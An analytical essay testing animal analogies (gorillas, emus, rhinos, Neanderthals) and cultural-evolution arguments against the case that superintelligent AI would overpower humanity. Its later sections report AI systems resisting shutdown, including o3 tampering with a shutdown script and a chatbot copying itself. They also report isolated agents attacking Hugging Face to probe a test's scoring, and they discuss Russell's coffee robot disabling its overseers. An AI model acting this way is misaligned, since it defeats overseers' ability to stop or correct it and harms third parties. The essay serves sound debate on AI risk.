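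The claim is more plausible for species that modern humans could have met. The Denisovans, an Asian sister group of the Neanderthals, disappeared after modern humans arrived. Like the Neanderthals, they left some of their DNA in living people. The small-bodied *Homo floresiensis* vanished from the Indonesian island of Flores about 50,000 years ago, around the time modern humans were passing through the region, though nobody has shown that the two ever met. But the last known *Homo erectus*, on Java, died more than 100,000 years ago, probably before any modern humans got there. That leaves a few suggestive cases, and researchers know only one of them in much detail.

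The forum post relied on a larger body of evidence, the extinction of big mammals on one continent after another soon after people arrived. Scientists still argue about how much of this was due to climate, but the pattern is strong, and far fewer species died out in Africa, where animals had evolved alongside humans. The author hopes that people might adapt to AI in a similar way, but the African animals had around 2 million years to adapt. Mammoths and giant sloths were also mostly prey, so their extinction is better evidence of what skilled hunters do than of what happens between rivals.

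Gorillas have brains of about 500 cubic centimetres, larger than several of the extinct relatives had. They fall outside the commenter's rule only because their line separated from ours before the chimpanzees' did. They survived the spread of modern humans by living in dense forest and eating leaves, stems and fruit that few people wanted. Their numbers fell when people found other uses for the forest.

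## Does greater intelligence bring power over others?

The analogies with gorillas, ants and Neanderthals work as warnings only if humans gained power over other animals by being cleverer. *Argument for AI x-risk from large impacts* (Grace, Young and Hart, 2024) quotes Richard Ngo's statement of this premise, that "it was our intelligence which allowed us to control the world". If he is right, a machine cleverer than people should be able to control them. If human control came from something else, a very clever machine might have no more power over us than a chess program has. Whether the machine would want control is a separate question.

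### Elephants, moths and the ladder of intelligence

Among other animals, intelligence and power don't go together. AI Impacts observes that elephants are much more intelligent than moths but have not dominated them in any clear sense. The project makes the same point about beetles in *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* and about gnats in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022).

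Elephants and moths may never really have competed, because elephants want very little that moths have. But gnats bite elephants, and an elephant's intelligence does not stop them. Leopards kill chimpanzees, though chimpanzees are surely more intelligent. If power rose steadily with intelligence, we would see it rise somewhere between insects and apes, and we don't. Only humans have power over almost every large animal. Either power begins above some level of intelligence that humans have passed, or humans have something else that other animals lack.

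Differences between people also suggest that greater intelligence brings only limited power. AI Impacts notes that people with an IQ of 130 earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ, that elected politicians are only slightly more intelligent than their voters, and that "MENSA isn't a major force in the world". Money, allies and a reputation for honesty also bring power, and the project knows of no reason to think that intelligence would eventually outweigh them all. This is weaker evidence than the elephants, because people of different ability live under the same laws and buy the same medicines and telephones, so being more intelligent gives a person few benefits that others can't buy.

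Kevin Kelly objects to ranking minds and thinks "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase. In *The AI Cargo Cult* (2017), he lists eight animals, including a parrot, an octopus and a gorilla, and says that nobody has evidence for putting them in order of intelligence. A squirrel can remember for years where it left several thousand acorns, which no human could do. He expects AIs to be similarly uneven. Machines as a class can outrun people, lift more and cut more precisely, he writes, but no single machine beats an average person at everything.

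Russell's reply about chimpanzees partly answers this, and Kelly's comparison with physical machines has a similar weakness. No single machine does everything a horse did, but cars, trucks and tractors together replaced most working horses. Still, anyone who relies on the premise should name the abilities that matter.

Kelly is right that thinking is only part of getting anything done. He uses "thinkism" to mean the belief that only a shortage of intelligence holds progress back. He argues that nobody could work out how cells age by reading every paper and thinking hard, because the answer depends on experiments that take months or years. Physicists a thousand times cleverer than today's would learn nothing new about particles without a collider. A machine trying to control people would likewise have to find out how they react to things, and it could not do all of that by thinking alone.

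### Cats and the Emu War

In *Superintelligence*, a 2016 talk in Zagreb, the programmer and essayist Maciej Cegłowski gave some comic examples of intelligence failing. He imagined Stephen Hawking trying to get his cat into a carrier. However much Hawking knew about cats, he could do nothing if the cat didn't want to go in. Cegłowski acknowledged that the example might seem unfair, because Hawking was almost completely paralysed, but argued that an AI would also start without a body, on a server somewhere, and would have to talk people into doing what it wanted. He then imagined Einstein, who could use his hands, trying the same thing, and thought the cat might still do pretty well.

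Einstein could have put the cat in its carrier with thick gloves and a towel, and Hawking could have asked a nurse to do it. Hawking got a great deal done by asking people, and a machine that could talk to people or pay them could do the same. People also control almost all of a cat's life, including where it lives, what it eats, whether it breeds and when it sees the vet, even if the cat can win the struggle at the carrier door.

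Cegłowski's last example is Australia's real campaign against its emus in the 1930s. He says Australia sent motorized troops with machine guns, and the birds scattered, avoided pitched battles and won. He tells the story for comic effect, and the actual campaign was much smaller than he describes.

In 1932 some 20,000 emus moved into the wheat country around Campion in Western Australia. They ate and trampled the crop and broke holes in the fences, which let rabbits in. Many of the farmers had fought in the First World War, and they asked the government for machine guns. The defence minister sent Major G. P. W. Meredith of the Royal Australian Artillery with two soldiers, two Lewis guns and 10,000 rounds of ammunition.

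The soldiers began shooting on 2 November, but the birds split into small groups and ran out of range. Two days later the soldiers waited in ambush near a dam as about a thousand emus approached, but the gun jammed after they had killed about a dozen. They then mounted a gun on a truck, which couldn't catch the emus and bounced too much for the gunner to fire. The army withdrew after less than a week, returned a few days later with more success, and left for good on 10 December. Meredith claimed 986 kills from 9,860 rounds, which is exactly ten rounds per bird and therefore suspect. Even if he was right, he had killed about 5 percent of the emus.

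Three men with an unsuitable weapon failed to drive away 20,000 fast-moving emus in about five weeks. Cegłowski is right that their intelligence gave them very little advantage in the field. But the government chose to send three men when it could have sent a thousand. It wanted to save some wheat cheaply, not to get rid of emus, and it lost interest once newspapers began to mock the operation.

The state then paid a bounty for dead emus. In six months of 1934, hunters claimed about 57,000 bounties, killing birds at roughly ten times Meredith's rate. Farmers also put up better fences. Emus still number more than half a million, and some still raid crops in dry years. Emus did much worse where hunters were persistent and the birds could not escape. Sealers and settlers wiped out the dwarf emus of King Island and Kangaroo Island within a few decades of arriving, using dogs and far less equipment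 than Meredith had.

The army's failure in the Emu War therefore mostly shows a lack of effort and motive, though it also shows that the more intelligent side's first plan can be bad. That is somewhat reassuring about AI, because people who survived an AI's clumsy first attempt could shut down data centres and change the law, whereas the emus couldn't use the army's few days' absence to prepare for its return. The American campaign against fire ants is a better example of a limit to human power, because the government kept it up for about twenty years and still failed.

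### Extinction by plants and by poachers

*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, an essay in the magazine Noema by the neuroscientist and computer scientist Richards, the Google vice president Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, argues from the history of extinction that superior intelligence is "not the key determinant" when one species wipes out another. Its main example comes from the Late Devonian, more than 350 million years ago, when land plants were spreading and diversifying. The plants probably changed the atmosphere and helped to cause a mass extinction that removed about three-quarters of all species, many of them presumably more intelligent than plants.

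A more recent case supports them better, because scientists have been able to watch it. A skin fungus, which has no brain, has wiped out about 90 species of frogs and other amphibians in the past half-century.

These cases show that a species can destroy another without being intelligent. The animal comparisons depend on a different claim, that enough intelligence would bring control, so a fungus killing frogs is not evidence against them. The elephants and moths are a more relevant objection, because in those cases the more intelligent species lacks control.

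Richards and colleagues also list the ways one species can drive another extinct: competing for resources, hunting or over-consumption, and changing the climate or habitat. They say that none of these applies to AI as it stands, because people supply it with energy, chips and networks, and it can't maintain itself. A superintelligence could do without people only after machines had taken over mining, shipping, power stations, chip factories and everything that connects them. They argue that this would be a long process and that people could intervene at each step. Until then, a superintelligence would preserve humanity because it would need people as much as people need oxygen-producing plants.

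Humans depend on plants, but they still clear forests, choose which crops grow where and breed plants to suit themselves. That dependence gives them a reason to keep a supply of plants, but not to leave plants alone. So the comparison suggests that sudden extermination is less likely while machines need people, but it does little to show that people would keep control. Richards and colleagues are right, though, that electricity and chips are a real constraint, and power-station workers, unlike plants, can go on strike.

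One published reply to the essay uses rhinos as an example. Humans are much weaker than rhinos but have driven them close to extinction, because of demand for horn, not out of malice. The reply attributes this to intelligence, which let people make weapons, track the animals and build vehicles to follow them. It concedes that an unarmed person in a cage with a hungry lion would die, and that intelligence did not decide most extinctions over millions of years. But it argues that over the past 100,000 years, one species has been so much more intelligent than the rest that nearly all of them are at its mercy.

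Traditional Chinese medicine used rhino horn mainly against fever, not for virility as stated in the reply. A bigger problem is that people in Africa had brains as large as ours 100,000 years ago, yet rhinos lived alongside them in large numbers until the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. Then rifles arrived, followed by trucks and a trade that could carry a horn from Kenya to Yemen or Taiwan. A modern poacher is probably no cleverer than a hunter of 50,000 years ago, but he has much better equipment, which thousands of other people invented, made and sold to him. If the poacher's own intelligence explained his power, rhinos would have been in danger far earlier.

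### Culture and the collective brain

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich has made the most developed case against attributing human power to individual brains. In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), he writes that humans are "not innately smart enough to explain the immense success of our species". He thinks people succeed because they learn from one another and so build up a stock of skills that no individual could have invented.

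In 1861 the explorers Robert Burke, William Wills and John King ran out of food at Cooper Creek in the Australian interior. The Yandruwandha people were living there comfortably, partly on flour they made from a fern called nardoo. The explorers copied them but left out some of the steps that remove a substance that destroys vitamin B1. Burke and Wills grew weaker while eating plenty of nardoo, and died. King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in. The Yandruwandha fared better because they had been taught how to prepare the food, not because they were more intelligent than the explorers.

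Experiments with apes suggest that the human advantage lies in learning from others. Darwinian Business' *Collective Brains* (2016) describes one that Henrich uses, in which Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave 15 tasks about the physical and social world to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 two-year-old children. The toddlers did about as well as the chimpanzees on physical problems, such as judging quantities, but were far better at learning by watching somebody else. Collins (2016), in his review *Henrich's The Secret of Our Success*, also cites a trained chimpanzee that remembered digits better than people did, but later experimenters found that people who practised as much could match it. The toddler comparison is better evidence, although the children were far from fully grown.

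AI Impacts makes the same argument by comparing Alice, an imaginary Stone Age genius, with Bob, an average person in the United States today. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob's advantages came mostly from the intelligence of people who lived between Alice's time and his. He also has banks, telephones and a legal system to help him deal with strangers. The project concludes that a machine only as clever as one human could do "nearly nothing" without anything like Bob's society behind it.

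Henrich and Muthukrishna (2023), in *What Makes Us Smart?*, call a network of people who learn from one another a collective brain. In one experiment they describe, participants learned to tie a series of climbing knots or to copy a complicated picture with photo-editing software, and each "generation" taught the next. Learners in some groups had access to more teachers than learners in others. Both kinds of group had natural talent, but only the better-connected groups could build on it, and after ten generations their worst performer did better than the best performer in the other groups.

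A simple model that Henrich published in 2004 shows why this might produce a threshold and not a steady rise. Suppose that everyone in each generation tries to copy the most skilled person. A typical learner falls short by an amount α. Attempts vary, with a spread β, and occasionally a learner surpasses the teacher. In a group of *N* learners, the best person's skill changes in each generation by an average of

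−α + β(0.58 + ln *N*)

where ln *N* is the natural logarithm of *N*. Skill therefore accumulates only if *N* is greater than e^(α/β − 0.58). If α is 8 times β, the group needs about 1,700 learners. If people are better at learning, or have better teachers, and α is only 5 times β, it needs about 80. A group of 500 would gradually lose its skills in the harder case and gradually improve them in the easier one, so a modest improvement in learning can turn decline into growth that never has to stop.

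The model omits most of the reasons why real people keep or abandon a technique. Henrich used it to explain why Aboriginal Tasmanians stopped making some kinds of tool after rising seas cut them off from the mainland, but some archaeologists strongly dispute this explanation. Krist Vaesen, who simulated the Neanderthals' extinction, and his colleagues argued in 2016 that the evidence linking population size to the complexity of tools was weak. Laboratory experiments support the link better than prehistoric evidence does. For the animal comparisons, though, group size matters less than whether members can accumulate skills at all, and the difference between humans and other species in this ability is not in dispute. Chimpanzees have some local customs, such as ways of cracking nuts, but none that have kept improving over thousands of years.

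### Whether culture depends on intelligence

People who think intelligence matters most can answer that culture depends on it. Chimpanzees raised in human homes have had as much human culture around them as any toddler. The psychologists Keith and Catherine Hayes brought up a chimpanzee called Viki as their own child from 1947, and after years of coaching she could say about four words. Speech is a hard test for chimpanzees because they control their voices poorly, and others later learned a hundred or more hand signs. But none acquired anything like a child's language, and none could have learned metalwork from a book. Culture therefore requires a capable brain, even if that brain can do little without other people.

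Henrich and Muthukrishna's own account of evolution supports this reply. They deny that human brilliance comes from innate brainpower, but they also think that brains and culture grew together. As useful knowledge built up, people who could learn more of it did better, so brains gained some 56 billion neurons over about 2 million years. In their view, the extra neurons were mainly for learning from others and teaching them, and less for solving problems alone. Anyone who counts learning and teaching as part of intelligence can accept nearly all of this and still say that humans rule because they are more intelligent.

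That makes the dispute partly about wording, which defenders of the premise have already changed. AI Impacts' wiki page on the second species argument attributes human dominance to "cognitive abilities", while *Ten arguments* attributes it to "cognitive and coordination abilities". The second wording is better because it would explain why elephants don't rule moths and why rhinos were safe until recently.

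The premise that survives is, roughly, that a population that can keep what its members learn, add to it and act on it together can usually get its way with populations that can't, if it makes the effort. *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly argues that ancestral brains improved steadily but that the improvement made little difference until culture let learning accumulate from one generation to the next.

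This version weakens the comparisons with animals, because gorillas and ants have not crossed the threshold, while humans and a society of machines would both have crossed it. People can read a machine's designs, copy its inventions and use other machines to oppose it. AI Impacts argues that a machine should be compared with a person who has the best available tools, including AI that has no goals of its own.

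Human history has many cases where both populations were past the threshold, and AI Impacts mentions colonies as an example. Stronger countries took control of weaker ones through ships, guns, money and organisation, though they were no more intelligent than the people they ruled. Colonised people learned to use all of these, along with the colonisers' own laws and political ideas, which helped most colonised countries eventually become independent. Many people suffered terribly first, and in Tasmania and elsewhere whole peoples were nearly destroyed. These cases suggest that a gap in collective ability can bring control even between equally intelligent groups, but that the weaker side may be able to close it. It is much less certain that people could close a gap with machines that kept improving.

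### What machines would need

Machines could get much of what culture gave humans more easily than humans did. In *AGI safety from first principles*, Ngo (2020) expected that superintelligence might arise partly from copying AIs, from cooperation among them and from their learning from one another. A person needs about twenty years to learn enough to be a useful engineer, and most of that knowledge is lost when they die. A company can copy a trained model in minutes, and the copy has everything the original learned. AI Impacts guesses that AI systems would also be better than people at absorbing humanity's stored information and at coordinating with one another. If so, AI looks more dangerous on Henrich's account than it does in a comparison of individual minds.

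Perfect copying is not enough, however. In Henrich's model, exact copying loses nothing (α = 0) but also produces no variation (β = 0), so skill stays the same. Improvement needs variety and some way of telling which variations are better. Henrich and Muthukrishna report that groups innovate more when their members think differently, and that too much contact can slow a group's progress by leading everyone to settle on the same early solution. For example, over a third of the cars made in the United States in 1900 were electric, but they largely vanished for a century after Ford's Model T appeared in 1908. A million copies of one model might all make the same mistake. Developers could reduce this problem by training many different models, and several companies already train competing ones.

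Some knowledge is also hard to get from text. AI Impacts points out that a factory embodies its designers' work, which even its owner may not have in writing. Henrich and Muthukrishna describe skills that people learn only through apprenticeship and practice. Machines could learn many of these skills if people let them work in the same places, using robots, cameras or a human who carries out their instructions.

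A person's power depends heavily on what AI Impacts calls affordances, the opportunities that society gives them, such as whether others employ them, pay them, listen to them or elect them. A machine with no legal rights can't own a company or sue for wages, and the income from its work goes to its owner. These obstacles depend on people's willingness to maintain them, and firms and governments that compete with each other have good reasons to give capable machines more authority. A machine that handled a ministry's correspondence could have considerable influence without owning anything.

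The total amount of AI thinking matters too. AI Impacts says that if all AI systems together were only slightly more capable than the mathematician John von Neumann, they probably couldn't take over the world, but if they matched a million human civilizations, they probably could. The project uses the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, to show how much less one brilliant person can do than a society. Even with von Neumann's help, the work took about 100,000 people several years.

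An AI program that thought ten times as fast as a person and ran all week, instead of for 40 hours, would do as much thinking as 42 people, so about 2,400 copies would do as much as a workforce of 100,000. Most of the people on the Manhattan Project, however, were building and running enormous plants in Tennessee and Washington State. The 2,400 copies could have replaced the physicists, and perhaps the managers, but the project would still have needed tens of thousands of people to pour concrete and watch dials.

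## Would machines that did not evolve want to compete?

A society of machines could be able to take control from people and never try to. Gorillas, ants, Neanderthals and modern humans compete for food, land and mates because they all descend from ancestors that left more offspring than their rivals did, but computers have no such ancestors. *The Selfish Machine*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises this objection, asking why a machine that natural selection did not make would want to dominate or destroy anyone. On this view, people might have reason to fear intelligent aliens, which presumably evolved, but not machines that people built.

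### Intelligence and the wish to dominate

The psychologist Steven Pinker, the best-known critic of this kind, wrote in *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating* (2015) that predictions of AI disaster "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". He defined intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal, which leaves the goal open. He argued that despots and serial killers exist because natural selection shaped certain circuits in one species of primate, and that AI might just as well develop "along female lines", able to solve problems but with no desire to dominate anyone.

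Pinker applied this to the animal analogy in a later essay, *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*. People reason that because humans domesticated or exterminated less intelligent animals, a superintelligent AI would do the same to humans. He thinks they confuse intelligence with motivation. He argues that humans combine reasoning with goals such as "dominating rivals and amassing resources" only because they are products of natural selection, which is competitive.

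Michael Shermer, the publisher of *Skeptic* magazine, made a similar argument on Edge in 2015. He wrote that evolution gave people emotions as shortcuts, so they feel hungry instead of counting calories, and want revenge instead of calculating their losses from an unfair bargain. Nobody has designed such emotions into computers, so he concluded that it would never occur to a computer to turn on us.

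In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019), the neuroscientist Tony Zador and Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, argued that intelligence doesn't produce a drive for domination any more than horns do. As evidence, they pointed to Asian elephants. The females cooperate closely without a clear hierarchy, while the males often fight for dominance because only the strongest get to mate. Males and females are presumably about equally intelligent, so intelligence can't explain the difference.

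The investor Marc Andreessen, whose firm backs AI companies, was more dismissive. In a 2023 essay quoted in AIwire's *‘AI Will Save the World’ Says Marc Andreessen* (2023), he called the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity a "profound category error", arguing that AI is not a living being that evolution has primed to fight for survival. He compared AI to a toaster, as Shin (2023) reported in *Fortune*. But whether a machine is alive doesn't settle much, since a chess program isn't alive and still captures its opponent's pieces.

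Pinker, Zador and LeCun are right that intelligence and goals are separate, and people who warn about superintelligence agree. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. This reassures Pinker because an intelligent machine need not want to rule people, but it worries Bostrom because the machine also need not want people to live.

The comparisons don't depend on a drive to dominate. People took the gorillas' forest because they wanted farmland, and hardly anybody did it to dominate the gorillas. But the wish for farmland also has an evolutionary history, since people clear land to feed themselves and their children. A more careful critic could therefore set dominance aside and argue that a machine with no hunger and no children would have no use for more land, or for more of anything.

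### Opportunities to stop

Gorillas did not design humans or choose what humans would want, and they could not switch humans off. People do design AI, and Pinker finds it bizarre to think that they would not build in safeguards as they went along, as the makers of table saws and cars did. In 2015 he expected progress to be slow, "with humans wielding the screwdriver at every stage". He advised against building a malevolent computer that nobody could turn off.

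Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, call this the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument. Before a superintelligence could destroy humanity, people would have to build it, give up control of the resources it runs on, automate the whole economy or give it access to terrible weapons, and then fail to shut it down. They could choose differently at each point. Eric Schmidt, then Google's executive chairman, asked whether people wouldn't notice what was happening and go about "turning these computers off".

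Shermer adds that any such disaster would require a long sequence of things to go wrong. In Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet*, he quotes the roboticist Alan Winfield, who lists five conditions, ending with "if we fail to pull the plug". If each condition had a 50 percent chance of being met, given that the earlier ones were, the chance of disaster would be about 3 percent. At 90 percent each, it would be 59 percent. The number of conditions therefore tells us little without an estimate of how likely each one is, and the early ones, which concern how capable AI becomes, look a good deal more likely than they did in 2014, when Winfield wrote.

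Swoboda and colleagues think there would be little chance to intervene once a superintelligence exists, because it could make money, persuade people, break into computers and hide copies of itself. They are more hopeful about the decision whether to build one, but doubt that people would recognize a dangerous system in advance or agree to stop. No leading AI company joined the six-month pause that the 2023 open letter called for. That is limited evidence about whether companies would agree to stop in the future, because nothing had yet gone badly wrong, and they might behave differently after a frightening accident.

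Another gap in the objection about hidden copies is that it assumes a machine would try to avoid being stopped. Pinker and Shermer deny that a machine would have that wish unless somebody gave it one.

### Harm without feelings

Torres (2017), in *Why superintelligence is a threat that should be taken seriously*, replied to Shermer, who had quoted the science writer Michael Chorost's view that an AI without feelings could not want anything. Torres answered that a bulldozer with its throttle wedged open needs no feelings to wreck a city, and that a heat-seeking missile needs none to hit its target. The bulldozer is a poor model of a superintelligence because it doesn't steer around people who block its path. The missile is a better one, since it follows a target that dodges, but both machines do damage only because a person started them.

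Torres also argues that people who worry about AI do not think it would resemble us. A machine's mind might be so different from a human's that nobody could predict what it would do, which Torres considers a reason for alarm. This answers Shermer but somewhat weakens the comparisons, because the less a machine resembles a human, the less anyone can infer about it from what humans did to gorillas.

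Shermer repeats a second argument from Chorost in Skeptic's *When It Comes to AI, Think Protopia, Not Dystopia or Utopia*. An AI that did want things would live among people who could reward and punish it, and would have to acquire a moral sense to get along with them. Many children learn to behave this way, but punishment also teaches them not to get caught, and it works only while their parents are stronger.

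Pinker responds to the fear of misunderstood goals, such as the paper-clip machine, by arguing that an AI brilliant enough to rewire brains would not be so stupid as to misread what people had asked for. But his own distinction between intelligence and goals counts against this argument. A machine could know exactly what people meant and still pursue something else, as a tax lawyer can know what a law was for and still use the loophole.

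### The robot that fetches coffee

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different goals would seek many of the same means, such as resources and survival. If it is true, a machine could compete with people without having evolved to. Several researchers argued about this in the comments when LeCun posted his and Zador's article on Facebook in 2019. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* records the exchange.

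Russell described a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. Suppose that somebody will switch it off on the way with probability *p*, and that it has a button that switches off the person instead. The robot will deliver one cup if it presses the button, and 1 − *p* cups on average if it doesn't. The best plan is therefore to press it, however small *p* is. Russell wrote that the robot needs no hatred, love of power or survival instinct to do this, only the aim of fetching the coffee.

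Zador objected that a real robot would run a risk by attacking people, who might retaliate or build other robots to protect themselves. If pressing the button leads to the robot's destruction with probability *r*, it can expect only 1 − *r* cups, and should press only if *r* is smaller than *p*. He added that a robot too powerful to fear retaliation could just as well put a force field around its off switch. Russell replied that he also wanted to avoid a robot nobody could ever switch off. Zador's point shows that the best plan depends on the circumstances, so the coffee robot example proves that a machine *can* have a reason to fight people, but doesn't show how often it would.

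LeCun answered that the robot would lose all interest in surviving once it had delivered the coffee, and that designers would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a very powerful machine open-ended goals without safeguards. One safeguard could be to subtract a penalty for harming people from the robot's reward for delivering coffee. If the robot had a 1-in-1,000 chance of being switched off during a single errand, a penalty worth more than a thousandth of a cup would outweigh the benefit of harming someone to prevent that.

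Now suppose the robot's goal is to deliver a cup every day for ten years, and each day there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that somebody switches it off for good. If it does nothing about this risk, it can expect to deliver about 970 of the 3,650 cups. If it could remove the risk permanently by disabling people once, it would gain nearly 2,700 cups, so only a penalty larger than that would deter it. LeCun's point about the finished errand therefore holds only for modest goals, and companies have obvious uses for machines with bigger ones.

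Designers could forbid the robot to harm anybody, whatever the reward, but they would then have to think of everything else to forbid, such as hiding or lying. Richard Mallah, another participant, wrote that there are too many such exceptions to list, and that companies have strong reasons to sell AI before they have got it right. Human Progress' *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren’t* argues, much as LeCun does, that properly designed systems have conditional goals that people control from outside. Russell would probably agree, since he wants people to design them that way, but he doubts that they are doing so.

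The one real case the participants argued about was Facebook, which LeCun said had stopped choosing what to show people by how many clicks it would get, because of the bad effects. He saw this as ordinary maintenance. Russell said it proved his point, because a company had given the wrong objective to a system that reached billions of people. Both were right, since Facebook chose a bad objective and then corrected it. It could do so because its software had no means of resisting. The dispute is about whether people would have the same chance with a far more capable system.

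Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI who moderated the discussion, suggested that LeCun and Zador were satisfied with a 99.9 percent probability of solving the problem, and that Russell was not. If failure killed everyone, the remaining 0.1 percent would amount to 8 million expected deaths. LeCun thought the question was premature because essentially no AI system was autonomous. That was fair in 2019, but it no longer holds because companies run models as agents.

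### Selection by competition

The computer scientist Dan Hendrycks thinks that evolution could shape AIs even though people build them. Natural selection does not require biology. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which he wrote with Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside, gives three conditions for natural selection from the biologist Richard Lewontin: individuals must differ, they must pass on their characteristics, and some variants must spread faster than others. AI meets all three if companies build different systems, base new ones on old ones and copy whatever succeeds.

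Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, imagines some companies telling their AIs never to break the law and less scrupulous ones telling theirs not to get caught. An AI that can break the law when nobody is looking has more options, so it will tend to do better, and rivals will copy it. If 1 percent of AIs start with the looser instruction, and their numbers grow 5 percent more than the others' each time companies replace their systems, they become the majority after about 94 rounds. That takes most of a century if companies replace their systems once a year, which gives lawmakers plenty of time, but less than two years if they do so every week. Hendrycks expects generations of AIs to become very short, perhaps only minutes long, as machines take over developing them.

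He calls such AIs selfish, meaning that their traits expand AIs' influence at people's expense, whatever the motive. An AI that helps engineers build a cleverer successor that they understand less well is selfish in this sense, even if it was only being helpful. The argument is hard for Pinker to answer because it doesn't assume that AIs would act like alpha males. It also predicts a loss of control more than a war.

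Some critics reply that people select AIs as they select dogs. Human Progress describes AI as domesticated, and domestication generally makes animals tamer. Selection produces something more dangerous when the variants that survive are the ones that escape human efforts to get rid of them. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) gives the examples of pests and antibiotic-resistant bacteria, and notes that after centuries of effort people have eradicated only one infectious disease, smallpox. (They have since eradicated a cattle disease too.)

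Today's AIs are more like dogs than bacteria, because most run in data centres whose owners decide which models to keep. But selection can also produce traits that breeders don't want. People who liked flat faces bred dogs that struggle to breathe. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of releasing it because the model flattered users excessively. The company said it had relied too much on users' short-term feedback. Users noticed the flattery, but they would get no such warning if selection favoured systems that hide their faults.

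### What training puts into a machine

Developers set a machine's goals less directly than Zador and LeCun suggested when they wrote that its intelligence can serve "whatever goals we set for it". Developers start with a program containing billions of adjustable numbers, give it tasks, score the results and change the numbers to improve the score. The score guides the changes, but nobody writes it into the program as an aim. LeCun pointed out in the 2019 exchange that trained systems carry out their tasks "with no regards to the objective". He meant this as reassurance that they would not look for new ways to achieve it, but it also means that choosing the right objective doesn't guarantee a machine that pursues it.

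In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained a program on a video game in which it had to reach a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the program usually ran past it to the end. It had learned to go right, which earned the same score during training as seeking the coin. Swoboda and colleagues write that developers understand little about how their systems work inside, and that tools for explaining them sometimes give plausible but wrong answers.

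Language models also learn from human writing, and to predict it they have to predict people's threats, boasts, rivalries and fears of death. A machine with no competitive ancestors could therefore learn competitive behaviour. Developers train the models further to be helpful, which suppresses most of this, but Shermer's assurance that nobody has designed human emotions into computers is weaker when computers learn from the writing of people who have those emotions.

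The second species argument needs a reason to expect machines to compete with people, as Richard Ngo acknowledged at the end of his 2020 report. Intelligence alone did not make humans successful, he wrote, because it also took "our relentless drive to survive and thrive". Human history therefore shows what intelligence and drive achieve together, but not what intelligence would do without the drive. Anyone who infers an AI takeover from that history needs another reason to expect AIs to have the drive. The likely candidates are instrumental convergence, competition between developers and faulty training, none of which depends on the gorilla analogy. Of his own four premises, Ngo had least confidence in the one that AIs would be autonomous agents with large-scale goals.

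### What recent systems have done

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work that led to modern AI, has told audiences that chatbots "want to survive like we do". Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) describes the test behind the remark. Researchers instructed a chatbot to promote renewable energy at all costs, because nothing else mattered. They then showed it a company email saying that it would be shut down because the company no longer wanted it to do this, and explaining how it might copy itself to another server. Hinton told the journalist that any agent intelligent enough to set itself subgoals will realize that it needs to survive. This is Russell's argument, which does not depend on a survival instinct. A chatbot that copies itself under such instructions is behaving like the coffee robot. Promoting something "at all costs" is also the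 kind of goal that LeCun said no sensible person would give a powerful machine.

In a 2025 test, Palisade Research gave OpenAI's model o3 some mathematics problems and warned it that the computer would shut down before it had finished. The researchers did not give it a goal of staying switched on, but it interfered with the shutdown program in 79 of 100 runs. When they told it to allow the shutdown, it still interfered in 7 of 100. Researchers at Google DeepMind then found that o3 stopped interfering if the instructions said clearly that shutting down took priority over finishing the problems. This suggests that o3 was trying to finish the problems and had no attachment to staying switched on. Palisade later reported that some other models interfered even when told not to, so clear instructions do not always work.

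The most serious case so far happened in July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. An investigation published in August by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers.

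Pinker, Zador and LeCun can fairly point out that METR did not identify a wish to dominate as the main motive. But the incident supports Russell's argument more, because he never said that machines would have such a wish. The agents attacked a company that was no rival or threat to them, apparently because it was blocking their access to something useful for their task. OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated, but the safeguard failed. People did notice the attack, as Schmidt said they would, but OpenAI did not work out that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July, a week after the attack ended. METR had to infer the agents' aims from what they wrote and did. The agents were also taking a hacking test, so they were already looking for ways to break into things, whereas an agent that books flights or answers customers' emails has less occasion to attack anyone.

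## Why these animals and not others?

Dogs have fared much better alongside humans than gorillas have. There are several hundred million dogs but only about 250,000 wolves, their nearest wild relatives. People who warn about AI compare humanity to animals that fared badly, but someone who wanted to reassure an audience could just as easily choose dogs. If speakers pick the animal to fit their conclusion, the comparison adds no evidence for that conclusion.

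### Barnett's objections

Matthew Barnett, who doubted that we can infer much about our fate from the Neanderthals', objects to AI comparisons more generally. *Against most, but not all, AI risk analogies* (Barnett, 2024) lists ten of them, including Russell's superior alien species that comes to be our slaves and Carlsmith's engineered virus that gets harder to contain once it is out. Barnett accepts that such comparisons can explain an idea, but he says that listeners mistake them for arguments and that speakers often intend them that way. He thinks listeners then believe they have been given "a specific, credible model of AI" when nobody has one, even if the speaker never claims that AI will behave like the virus or the aliens.

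Barnett's main example of selective choice comes from Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk. She told the podcast host Rob Wiblin that developing AI is like raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee. The animal may be charming, but however well you bring it up, it could "tear off your face when it's an adult". Barnett asks why she chose a chimpanzee and not a golden retriever. He agrees that the chimpanzee shows that a carefully raised AI *could* turn out badly, but he sees no reason to think it a better guide than the retriever to what is likely.

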